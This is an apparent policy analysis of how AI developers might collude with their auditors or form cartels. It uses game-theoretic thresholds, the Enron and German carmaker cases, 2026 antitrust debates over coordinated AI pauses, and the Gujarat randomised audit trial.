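A dollar of penalty has the same effect whichever side pays it, because the developer can compensate the auditor for its risk. But the developer can pay much larger penalties, while an auditor worth $0.5 billion can't lose $5 billion. To bring the threshold down to 20 percent, the two would have to lose $24 billion in total if exposed, nearly all of it from the developer.

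If a regulator also took away the developer's $4.8 billion gain, on top of the $10 billion that exposure would cost it, the threshold would fall from 46 to 31 percent. That might be difficult once customers have moved to the new model. A regulator could instead make a false pass less valuable by shortening the delay that an honest report would cause, as in the last two rows of the table.

Penalties on individual auditors may deter collusion better than fines on their firm, because money can't fully compensate someone for prison or the end of a career. Financial regulators can already bar accountants from the industry for breaking independence rules.

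A higher chance of exposure deters both the developer and the auditor. If 12 people know about a deal and each has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 46 percent, just enough to prevent the deal in the original case. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, argue that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns. Such protection would help least against a tacit understanding between two executives, which others may not know about.

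### Payment without a bribe

Tirole expected most hidden payments to take a form other than money. A developer could reward an auditor in several ways:

- It could promise future audits, or a longer contract at a higher fee.
- It could offer early or deeper access to its models, which matters even to a nonprofit that refuses fees.
- It could buy consulting or other services from the same firm.
- It could invest in the auditor or buy it outright.
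- It could offer jobs to the people who carry out the audit.

Benefits such as consulting contracts and jobs can be ordinary business, and they become collusion only if they depend on what the auditor reports. A consulting contract signed a year after a clean report might be a reward, or the firm might have been the best candidate. Jobs are a particular problem because they go to individuals. By the time anyone exposes a false pass, the person responsible may have left the auditor and have little to lose if it collapses.

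Large firms offer more ways to hide a payment because they sell many services. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that traditional audit firms' varied businesses and webs of subcontracts could weaken audits of online platforms. In Tirole's model, the principal loses when the supervisor and agent can later sign a contract that the main contract didn't restrict, which is a reason to worry about subcontracts in particular.

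Indirect payments are often inefficient. If each dollar the developer spends is worth only *λ* dollars to the auditor, the threshold becomes *G*/(*D* + *A*/*λ*). With *λ* at 0.1, the threshold falls from 46 to 32 percent, and doubling the auditor's penalty lowers it to 24 percent. Penalties on auditors are therefore more useful when developers can pay auditors only inefficiently.

Some indirect payments, however, give the auditor much more than they cost the developer. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $100 million for consulting that it values at $90 million, and the auditor makes a $20 million profit. The developer has given the auditor $20 million at a net cost of $10 million. Giving an evaluator access to a model may cost the developer even less, and the evaluator's research may depend on that access.

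### Whether reputation prevents deals

Reputation can keep an auditor honest if its future business is worth more than any bribe. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that inspects products from a series of producers. Buyers learn a product's true quality after using it, and if the certifier lied, they never trust it again.

Let *p* be the certifier's fee and *c* its cost of inspecting a product. Only the better producers pay for honest certification, so the certifier expects a profit of (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) per period. A poor producer would pay up to 1 − *p* for the top rating. With *λ* again the value to the certifier of each dollar of bribe, the condition for honesty is

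*λ*(1 − *p*) ≤ *δ*(1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*),

where *δ* is the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. The right-hand side is the value of all future profits from honest work.

If inspection is free, the fee is 0.25 and *λ* is 1, the largest bribe is 0.75 and the honest profit is 0.125 per period. The certifier stays honest only if it values its future business at six or more periods' profit. If it shared the market equally with one rival, its profit would halve, and it would have to value its future business at 12 or more periods of that smaller profit. With four rivals, the minimum would be 30 periods. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly and requires fees well above cost, because a certifier that earns nothing from honest work has no future profit to lose by taking a bribe.

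Reputation is probably a weaker defence in AI auditing. In the illustrative case, the developer would pay $2.8 billion, which equals 140 years of fees at $20 million a year. Buyers in the model also discover every lie. If they discovered only half, the single certifier would have to value its future at 12 periods' profit instead of six.

A certifier may be able to reduce the temptation to collude by giving less precise ratings. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, find that imprecision limits the bribes a certifier can obtain. For example, an AI developer might pay less for a false "pass" than for a false top score. But publishing less of the evidence behind a rating would make a lie harder to expose, so this finding isn't a good argument for secret audits.

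### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits in accounts that its auditor, Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. According to Raji and colleagues, many people believe that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing the client, contributed to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

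Andersen knew that Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 some of its partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron, whose fees they thought could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass, an accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's practices, off Enron work. Andersen's auditors had offices in Enron's building, and several of Enron's finance executives had worked for Andersen.

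None of this proves that Andersen struck a deal with its client. Strausz notes that there were no direct bribes and says only that Andersen allegedly received lucrative work in return for favourable audits. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents. A jury convicted it in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Fee dependence and a shared outlook could explain much of what happened without an agreement to hide findings.

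Fee dependence can't explain Andersen's conduct at the level of the whole firm. Its worldwide annual revenue was about $9.3 billion, and Enron provided less than 0.6 percent of that. Even if an honest report had been certain to lose Enron as a client, the firm would have been better off reporting honestly as long as the chance of exposure was above 0.6 percent. But the partners responsible for Enron, like those in the local offices that Reynolds and Francis studied, had much more to lose than the firm did if the client left.

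AI auditors could also sell other services to the developers they audit and work closely with their staff, as Andersen did with Enron. An embedded evaluator gets to know the company better, but Andersen's auditors knew Enron well and still approved its misleading accounts. Developers might also press an auditor to replace a specialist who raises awkward questions, as Enron did.

Collusion may be less likely to be exposed in AI. Enron ran out of money, which forced investigators to examine its accounts, but a dangerous AI capability might stay hidden until someone uses it. Investigators could also judge Enron's transactions against detailed accounting rules, whereas the White House Accord leaves the standards to the companies.

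After the scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies. This suggests that inspecting auditors can improve their work, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

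The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors can do for the companies they audit. Strausz warns that this could make collusion more likely, because an auditor with less future income has less to lose. That would be true of income that depends on the auditor's public reputation, but a client can withdraw consulting work after an honest report, so an auditor may stay silent to keep it. Most of the evidence that Raji and colleagues review supports separating auditing from consulting. In one study, financial auditors did worse audits when their clients were willing to buy other services from them later. Another study found no such effect on the quality of independent expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

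### Whether several auditors are harder to corrupt

Bova and colleagues argue that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of its auditors if it had many with overlapping responsibilities. They add that government monitoring would make a secret deal riskier. The argument is informal, since their model doesn't include collusion.

Strausz's conclusion that one certifier is best seems to contradict this, but his model assumes that each producer uses at most one certifier. Adding certifiers in his model therefore divides the clients among them without letting any certifier catch another's lie, whereas several auditors of the same developer can expose one another.

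Paying more auditors deters the developer only slightly. With three auditors in the illustrative case, the total loss from exposure rises from $10.5 billion to $11.5 billion, and the threshold for preventing a deal falls from 46 to 42 percent. Adding auditors helps mainly because any one of them may refuse. Suppose each auditor has an 80 percent chance of accepting, their decisions are independent, and a refusal always leads to exposure. The chance of exposure is then 36 percent with two auditors, which is too low to prevent a deal, and 49 percent with three, which is high enough.

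Using three evaluators makes collusion harder only if all three can find the same problem. If a developer uses one for biological risks, another for cybersecurity and a third for its internal controls, it has to collude only with the one that found the problem, so three evaluators could provide no more protection than one.

Real overlap would be hard to achieve with about five experienced private evaluators, or with the five IVOs that Connecticut's pilot allows, since some may specialise in different risks. The auditors' decisions also may not be independent, because the auditors could all hope for work from the same few developers, hire from the same small pool of experts, or rely on the same subcontractor. Bova and colleagues also suggest that AI companies might buy new auditors, or that large auditors might buy small ones.

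Overlapping audits still help catch honest mistakes. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that they are likely to catch more risks, though Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from the extra work. The paper also acknowledges that audits can create false confidence. Several clean reports would be especially misleading if readers wrongly believed the auditors were independent.

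### Evidence from AI audits

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI developer buying an auditor's silence. The closest cases that Raji and colleagues describe are audits of hiring software in which the auditor's independence was compromised, but without evidence of a deal. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consulting company ORCAA, controlled its scope and announced the results through its own public relations channels. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, took part in a "cooperative audit" in which it helped choose the auditors' questions.

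The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that AI auditors resist such deals. Paid audits of frontier developers have barely begun, most contracts are private, and outsiders can't tell a false pass from an honest one. Bova and colleagues suggest that researchers develop formal tests for collusion, drawing on methods that have produced evidence for antitrust cases. With so few developers, though, such tests would have little data.

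## Agreements among developers: safety cooperation and cartels

A few developers can keep an agreement more easily than many, whether they want to slow down dangerous work or raise prices. In the standard model of a price cartel, two firms keep their deal if they value the next period's profit at least 50 percent as much as the current period's, and that threshold rises to 83 percent for six firms. Safety promises are harder to police than prices because rivals can't see how much safety work a company does. An auditor that served every developer could check those promises, but it would also learn secrets that could help a cartel. In the United States, developers that agreed to pause together would risk an antitrust lawsuit. In 2026, AI companies asked for an exemption, which many competition experts oppose.

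### Why small cartels last

Suppose *n* identical firms agree to charge what a monopolist would. Together they earn *M* per period, so each earns *M*/*n*. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns almost all of *M*, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and no firm makes a profit again.

As before, *δ* is today's value of a dollar of profit one period from now. Keeping the deal is worth *M*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) to each firm, and cheating is worth *M*. The cartel therefore holds if

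*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The minimum is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.83 for six and 0.92 for twelve. It rises because each extra firm shrinks each member's share of the cartel's profit, while a firm that cheats still takes the whole market.

The model assumes that the firms sell the same product at the same cost, that customers always buy from the cheapest, and that everyone sees every price after one period. It also assumes that no new competitor enters and no authority fines anyone. AI developers don't fit these assumptions well. Their products differ, and open-weight developers can undercut them. OpenAI's cheaper models also seem to have won business from Anthropic in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a price cartel.

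Rapid progress makes a price cartel less stable, because a firm that may soon lose its customers to a better model has less future profit to protect. Suppose that a period is one year, that developers value a dollar next year at 90 cents, and that each year there is a 30 percent chance that a new model upends the market. The effective discount factor *δ* is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is high enough to sustain a cartel of two firms but not three. If the developers paused for safety reasons and the chance of upheaval fell to 5 percent, *δ* would rise to about 0.86, enough for six firms. A pause that makes AI safer could therefore also make it easier to fix prices.

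### Promises that are hard to check

Anyone can look up a price, but a developer can't easily tell whether a rival has moved researchers from safety to other work. Suppose the other firms discover cheating with probability *m* in each period, and the cheat keeps the extra profit until they do. The condition for the cartel becomes

*m* ≥ (*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

With a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, two firms can sustain the agreement only if the chance of discovering cheating is at least 11 percent per period. The minimum rises to 22 percent for three firms and 56 percent for six. Twelve firms couldn't sustain the agreement even if they were certain to discover any cheating.

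Breaking a safety pact is less tempting than undercutting a cartel, because a developer that skips safety work doesn't win every customer overnight. But the punishment is also milder, since the developers go back to racing and still make money. The general condition is

*m* ≥ (gain/loss) × (1 − *δ*)/*δ*,

where the gain is the extra profit per period from cheating, and the loss is the profit per period that the cheat gives up once the pact collapses. If cheating raises a developer's profit by 15 percent and a renewed race lowers it by 10 percent, the others need about a 17 percent chance of discovering it. If the race lowers profit by only 5 percent, they need 33 percent. (These figures are illustrative.) The number of developers no longer appears in the formula, but it still matters indirectly, because each developer can watch two rivals more closely than eleven.

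Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. Developers trust each other, gain a lot if they all cooperate, and lose a lot if none of them does. Each developer also loses little if it cooperates and the others don't, and gains little if it fails to cooperate when the others do. Audits can help most with trust, by replacing some of it with evidence.

Penalties can make a company lose more by breaking an agreement. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to an earlier model of a race between two companies. Each company could promise to develop safely or make no promise. If a company broke its promise, its rival or an outside institution slowed it down. In the dilemma zone, this led to more safe development than punishment without promises. It also left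 companies free to take risks where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. The White House Accord also relies on voluntary promises, but it creates no legal penalty for breaking them.

### What developers might agree on

Developers could make agreements with very different aims:

- They could restrain risky development, for example by holding back any model that fails a test for help with biological weapons.
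- They could fix prices or exclude rivals, for example by refusing to rent computing power to newcomers.
- They could hold down safety effort or audit standards, for example by promising that none of them will accept an audit longer than two weeks.

A single agreement among developers on "safety standards" could restrain risky development, fix prices or weaken audits. Restraining risky development may benefit the public even though it reduces competition, while price-fixing and weak audits benefit only the developers. It is useful to distinguish agreements that set minimum standards from those that set maximum ones. A careful company can still test a new model for eight weeks if the agreement requires at least four, but not if it allows at most four.

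### How carmakers held back pollution controls

The German car industry is an example of a maximum standard. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much fluid their cars would use. These choices affect how thoroughly a car can clean its exhaust.

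In July 2021 the European Commission concluded that the companies had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted taking part. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price-fixing or division of markets. It did not object to some of what the engineers had discussed, such as a common filler neck for the tanks and quality standards for the fluid.

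A similar American case from 1969 ended more mildly. The Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay devices that reduce air pollution from cars. The carmakers had presented their cooperation, which included sharing patents, as a joint effort against smog. They settled the same year without admitting guilt or paying a fine. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license patents to others royalty-free.

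Both industries were concentrated, and their companies had legitimate reasons to meet. Regulators could measure exhaust emissions and compare them with a legal limit. Most dangers from AI have no equivalent limit, so a joint decision by developers to do less about safety would be harder to notice.

Developers could also keep audit standards low by jointly threatening to leave an auditor. Under the earlier assumptions about an auditor's incentives, an auditor with six equal clients does better to be honest when the chance that someone exposes a false pass is at least 10 percent. If all six agreed to leave whenever one of them left over an honest report, that chance would have to be at least 60 percent, the same as for an auditor with a single client.

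### When two companies hold back

Companies may also restrain themselves without a binding agreement if they fear a disaster that would ruin them all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can develop AI at any speed, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than capability does at full speed. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can happen that permanently ends both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

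Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under "racing", both companies always go at full speed. Under "pacing", companies that are level and no further ahead than safety allows advance only as fast as safety does. A company that gets ahead of its rival eventually pauses until safety or the rival catches up. The outcome depends on the danger:

- If the danger is low, the companies race, and permanent pacing can't last.
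- If it is intermediate, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.
- If it is high, pacing can last and constant racing can't.

A special case shows what "high" and "low" mean here. Suppose the rate of disaster is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety, profits grow at a rate *k* when both companies race, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that two level companies both prefer pacing to racing forever if

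*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)*k*.

If, for example, racing makes profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the annual rate of disaster, *λ*, has to be at least 10 percent for the companies to hold back. At 9 percent, both would rather race than accept slower growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, pacing would slow growth less and the threshold would fall to 5 percent. Companies that cared about harm to the public would hold back sooner, but the model does not include that concern.

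An agreement is probably most useful at intermediate levels of danger, where it could give each company confidence that the other will hold back. When the danger is low, each would gain by breaking it, so someone would have to enforce it. Gan's common rule on speed, for example, binds every lab and doesn't rely on each one's self-interest.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where rivals see a new capability only after a delay. A company that breaks the pact can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. If safety advances at half of full speed, a company that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

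An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion about companies that can stop but never restart. It shows that if two companies see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same. Fudenberg and Koh add that this argument extends to more than two companies. The companies may instead race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to never stop.

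Better monitoring doesn't always help. When trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, and monitoring has to improve further before both stop at once.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

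### The double role of a shared auditor

An auditor that serves every developer could provide the missing information. Suppose a pact among three developers holds only if they have at least a 22 percent chance of discovering a cheat, as in the cartel example with *δ* at 0.9, but they have only a 10 percent chance on their own. An auditor with an independent 15 percent chance would raise the total to 23.5 percent, slightly more than the pact needs. The auditor could also examine unreleased models, which would shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

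The same calculation applies if the developers have agreed to fix prices. An auditor may know each developer's release dates, computing budget and unreleased models. If the auditor told the leading developer that its closest rival was six months behind, the leader could safely delay a better model or keep its prices high without having to speak to the rival.

The auditor could limit what rivals learn about each other by reporting only whether each developer had kept its promise. But rivals can still learn from a failed test that a competitor's model will be late. Averages reveal more when there are few developers. If an auditor publishes the average safety spending of two companies, each can use its own figure to work out the other's exactly. With six companies, each learns only the average of the other five.

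Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend in court than a direct agreement between developers. It would still carry some legal risk, because one company's failed test would stop another company's product.

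Competitors that rely on a shared source can act alike even without an agreement. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI models bid in simulated auctions, using three versions of each model with different instructions. After allowing for the features of each auction, bids from versions of the same model were slightly correlated (0.053), while bids from different models were almost uncorrelated. The paper also proves that firms can coordinate profitably while each firm's bids look competitive on their own, so checking one firm at a time can't detect the coordination. The measured effect is small and concerns bidding, not safety. But a regulator worried about a shared auditor would similarly have to compare developers' behaviour, because each company's decisions might look reasonable on their own.

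Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that three of them use it to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. Felstead found very few public details about how the forum's information-sharing works, so outsiders can't judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

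### Antitrust law in 2026

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification.

A common minimum standard for safety tests would probably fall under the rule of reason. A joint pause is riskier because, as Felstead points out, it takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and selling products. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

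Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because a catastrophe could hurt so many outsiders, but a company's lawyers might not want to risk years of litigation. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused.

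On 18 September 2026, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI development, according to Hetzscholdt's commentary on the Buist lawsuit (2026). Eleven days later, all four companies signed the Accord and agreed to meet regularly. Meeting is not illegal, but the German carmakers' cartel operated through regular technical meetings. Participants who discuss test methods could easily move on to discussing release dates. Even if federal officials approved of the meetings, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

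Legal uncertainty may already be preventing useful work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic conducted a joint safety evaluation that covered only models the public could already use. An analysis cited by the International Center for Law & Economics suggests that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from testing each other's unreleased models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from the Frontier Model Forum's director, who said that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models. But companies also have other reasons not to cooperate, including commercial rivalry and personal dislike, and can easily use the law as an excuse.

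The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear "safe harbours", meaning kinds of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity that the agencies would promise not to challenge. Companies and legislators have several options:

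| Route | What it would offer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance from the agencies | A statement of which collaborations they accept | Private plaintiffs and states could still sue |
| Agency review of a specific plan | An opinion before the companies act | Often takes months |
| Safe harbour in law | A defence in court for listed kinds of cooperation | Companies might use it as cover for a cartel |
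| Legal duty to stop at set thresholds | Companies would obey a law, so they would need no agreement | Legislators would have to choose the thresholds |

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 by two Democrats and two Republicans, would create a safe harbour for companies to share information about certain dangers, help each other address them, and coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. The bill lists six kinds of danger, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI.

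To use this defence, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed danger. It would also have to notify the Department of Justice before any coordinated delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law or was likely to increase the danger. Just Security's article argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but its authors helped shape the bill. The department would still need enough technical knowledge to tell a real danger from an excuse.

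The bill follows a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies still hesitated, so the next year Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. But sharing a description of an attack restricts competition much less than agreeing to delay a product.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

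On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a developer would have to prove its safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

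OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), it is based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word fragment before the later stages of training, with lower values being better. GPT-3.5 had a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test. Assuming natural logarithms, its perplexity was about 2.7, as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments each time. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1.

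Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with two objections. Each developer measures perplexity on its own private code, so their scores aren't comparable. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs, which Kaplan warned could be more dangerous. A limit on perplexity alone would not have distinguished OpenAI's GPT-4o from o1, because they have almost the same loss, about 0.904, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

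Kaplan's first objection seems solvable, since a shared auditor could keep a secret set of text and test every developer's models on it. The second is harder to solve because developers would have to agree on a measure that covers all stages of training and is hard to game. Kaplan also discussed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, whereas neither of OpenAI's essays proposed any outside checks. If developers scored themselves on private data, rivals would be unlikely to catch cheating, and the agreement would depend mostly on trust.

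### Whether to make room for cooperation

Supporters of safety cooperation argue that a developer that slowed down alone would lose too much ground to competitors. Felstead notes that a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause drew tens of thousands of signatures, yet no developer paused. Anthropic has since indicated that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On this view, antitrust law could prevent the one kind of agreement that might reduce the danger. But Felstead wants only a narrow exception, with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

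Large AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

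Antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as carmakers were accused of doing in 1969. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

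Some officials see little need to restrain competition. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, who called it a blessing to have at least five frontier developers that keep overtaking each other. This turnover is good evidence of competition, but it doesn't show that the competition is safe, because developers in a dangerous race would also keep overtaking each other.

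An agreement could entrench the leaders or erode their advantage, depending on its terms. A limit on capability would by itself erode the leader's advantage, because it stops the most advanced developer first and lets others catch up. A requirement for expensive safeguards is harder on small companies, especially if the leaders write the requirements. OpenAI's proposal contains both, and its effect on competition would depend on who decides whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

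The case for allowing common minimum standards is fairly strong, since each developer could still do more than the minimum and compete on everything else. A joint pause needs closer supervision because it restricts output by design. Public notice, a fixed end date and an auditor that the developers can't jointly dismiss would make it harder to turn a pause into a cartel. A law that set the same limit for every developer would make an agreement unnecessary, but developers would still have a strong interest in how legislators wrote it.

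## Ways to choose and pay auditors when developers are few

Auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial among polluting factories in India, where this change, along with regular rechecks and pay for accuracy, cut false reports by about 80 percent. Much of that system could work with only about six AI developers. A levy of less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would fund a testing body as large as the UK AI Security Institute, and government testers can cover six companies more easily than hundreds. Having insurers pay auditors looks less promising, because six developers are too few to spread the cost of a catastrophe.

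### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants used the new system and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

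1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever it reported.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

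Under the old system, plants paid auditors an average of 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken. Near the end of the trial, the researchers sent engineers to recheck plants in the old system. The engineers found 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported 85 percent. Many of the false readings were just below a limit, which made the plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously good.

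Under the new system, the gap between auditors' and engineers' findings shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at their plants under the old system, so better auditors don't explain the change.

In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. This estimate is somewhat fragile, as it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst polluters, so they had the most to fear from an honest audit.

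The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Rechecks would do little if plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again, and an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover its costs would still skimp on the work.

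### What would be different in AI

A similar trial with six developers could prove very little. There are only 20 ways to choose which three join a new system, so even if all three did better than the other three, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 20.

AI auditors also lack an agreed way to check whether a finding is correct. The Indian engineers could take another sample and compare it with a legal limit, but AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, Krywko reports. According to a critical article in Fortune (2026), the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered did not identify the auditor, probably because AI auditing has no enforceable standards. When two AI auditors disagree,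 one of them may simply have used a better test. Paying auditors for accuracy could then reward them for copying the checker's methods, even where those methods miss problems.

Rechecks could still work if the regulator repeated one in five individual tests at every developer. Repeating whole audits for one developer in five would cover only about one company a year. Suppose an auditor has to fake three results to hide a problem. If each test has an independent 20 percent chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one fake is repeated is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. If a repeat always exposed the fake, that would be just enough to deter the illustrative deal over a false pass worth $4.8 billion, which stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 46 percent.

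Truthful reports may also have less effect on AI developers than they had on Gujarat's factories. The state's regulator regularly punished violations, whereas the White House Accord contains no penalties.

### Comparing the arrangements

An auditor can fail by missing a fault, by keeping quiet about one it has found, or by making a deal with the developer. The table shows which of these failures each arrangement mainly addresses and whether it could work with about six developers.

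| Arrangement | Mainly improves | Main cost | How it can fail | Works with six developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | Reporting | Some poor matches between auditor and developer | Too few qualified auditors, or political favouritism | Yes, if the pool is large enough |
| Industry levy | Reporting | A small share of revenue | Developers still choose the auditor | Yes |
| Payment by insurers | Finding and reporting | Premiums | Losses are too rare or too large | Poorly for catastrophes |
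| Public auditors | Finding and reporting | Hundreds of specialists | Slow hiring or political pressure | Yes |
| Several auditors per developer | Finding and resisting deals | Duplicated work and wider access to secrets | Auditors divide the risks or share a test | Only for the gravest risks |
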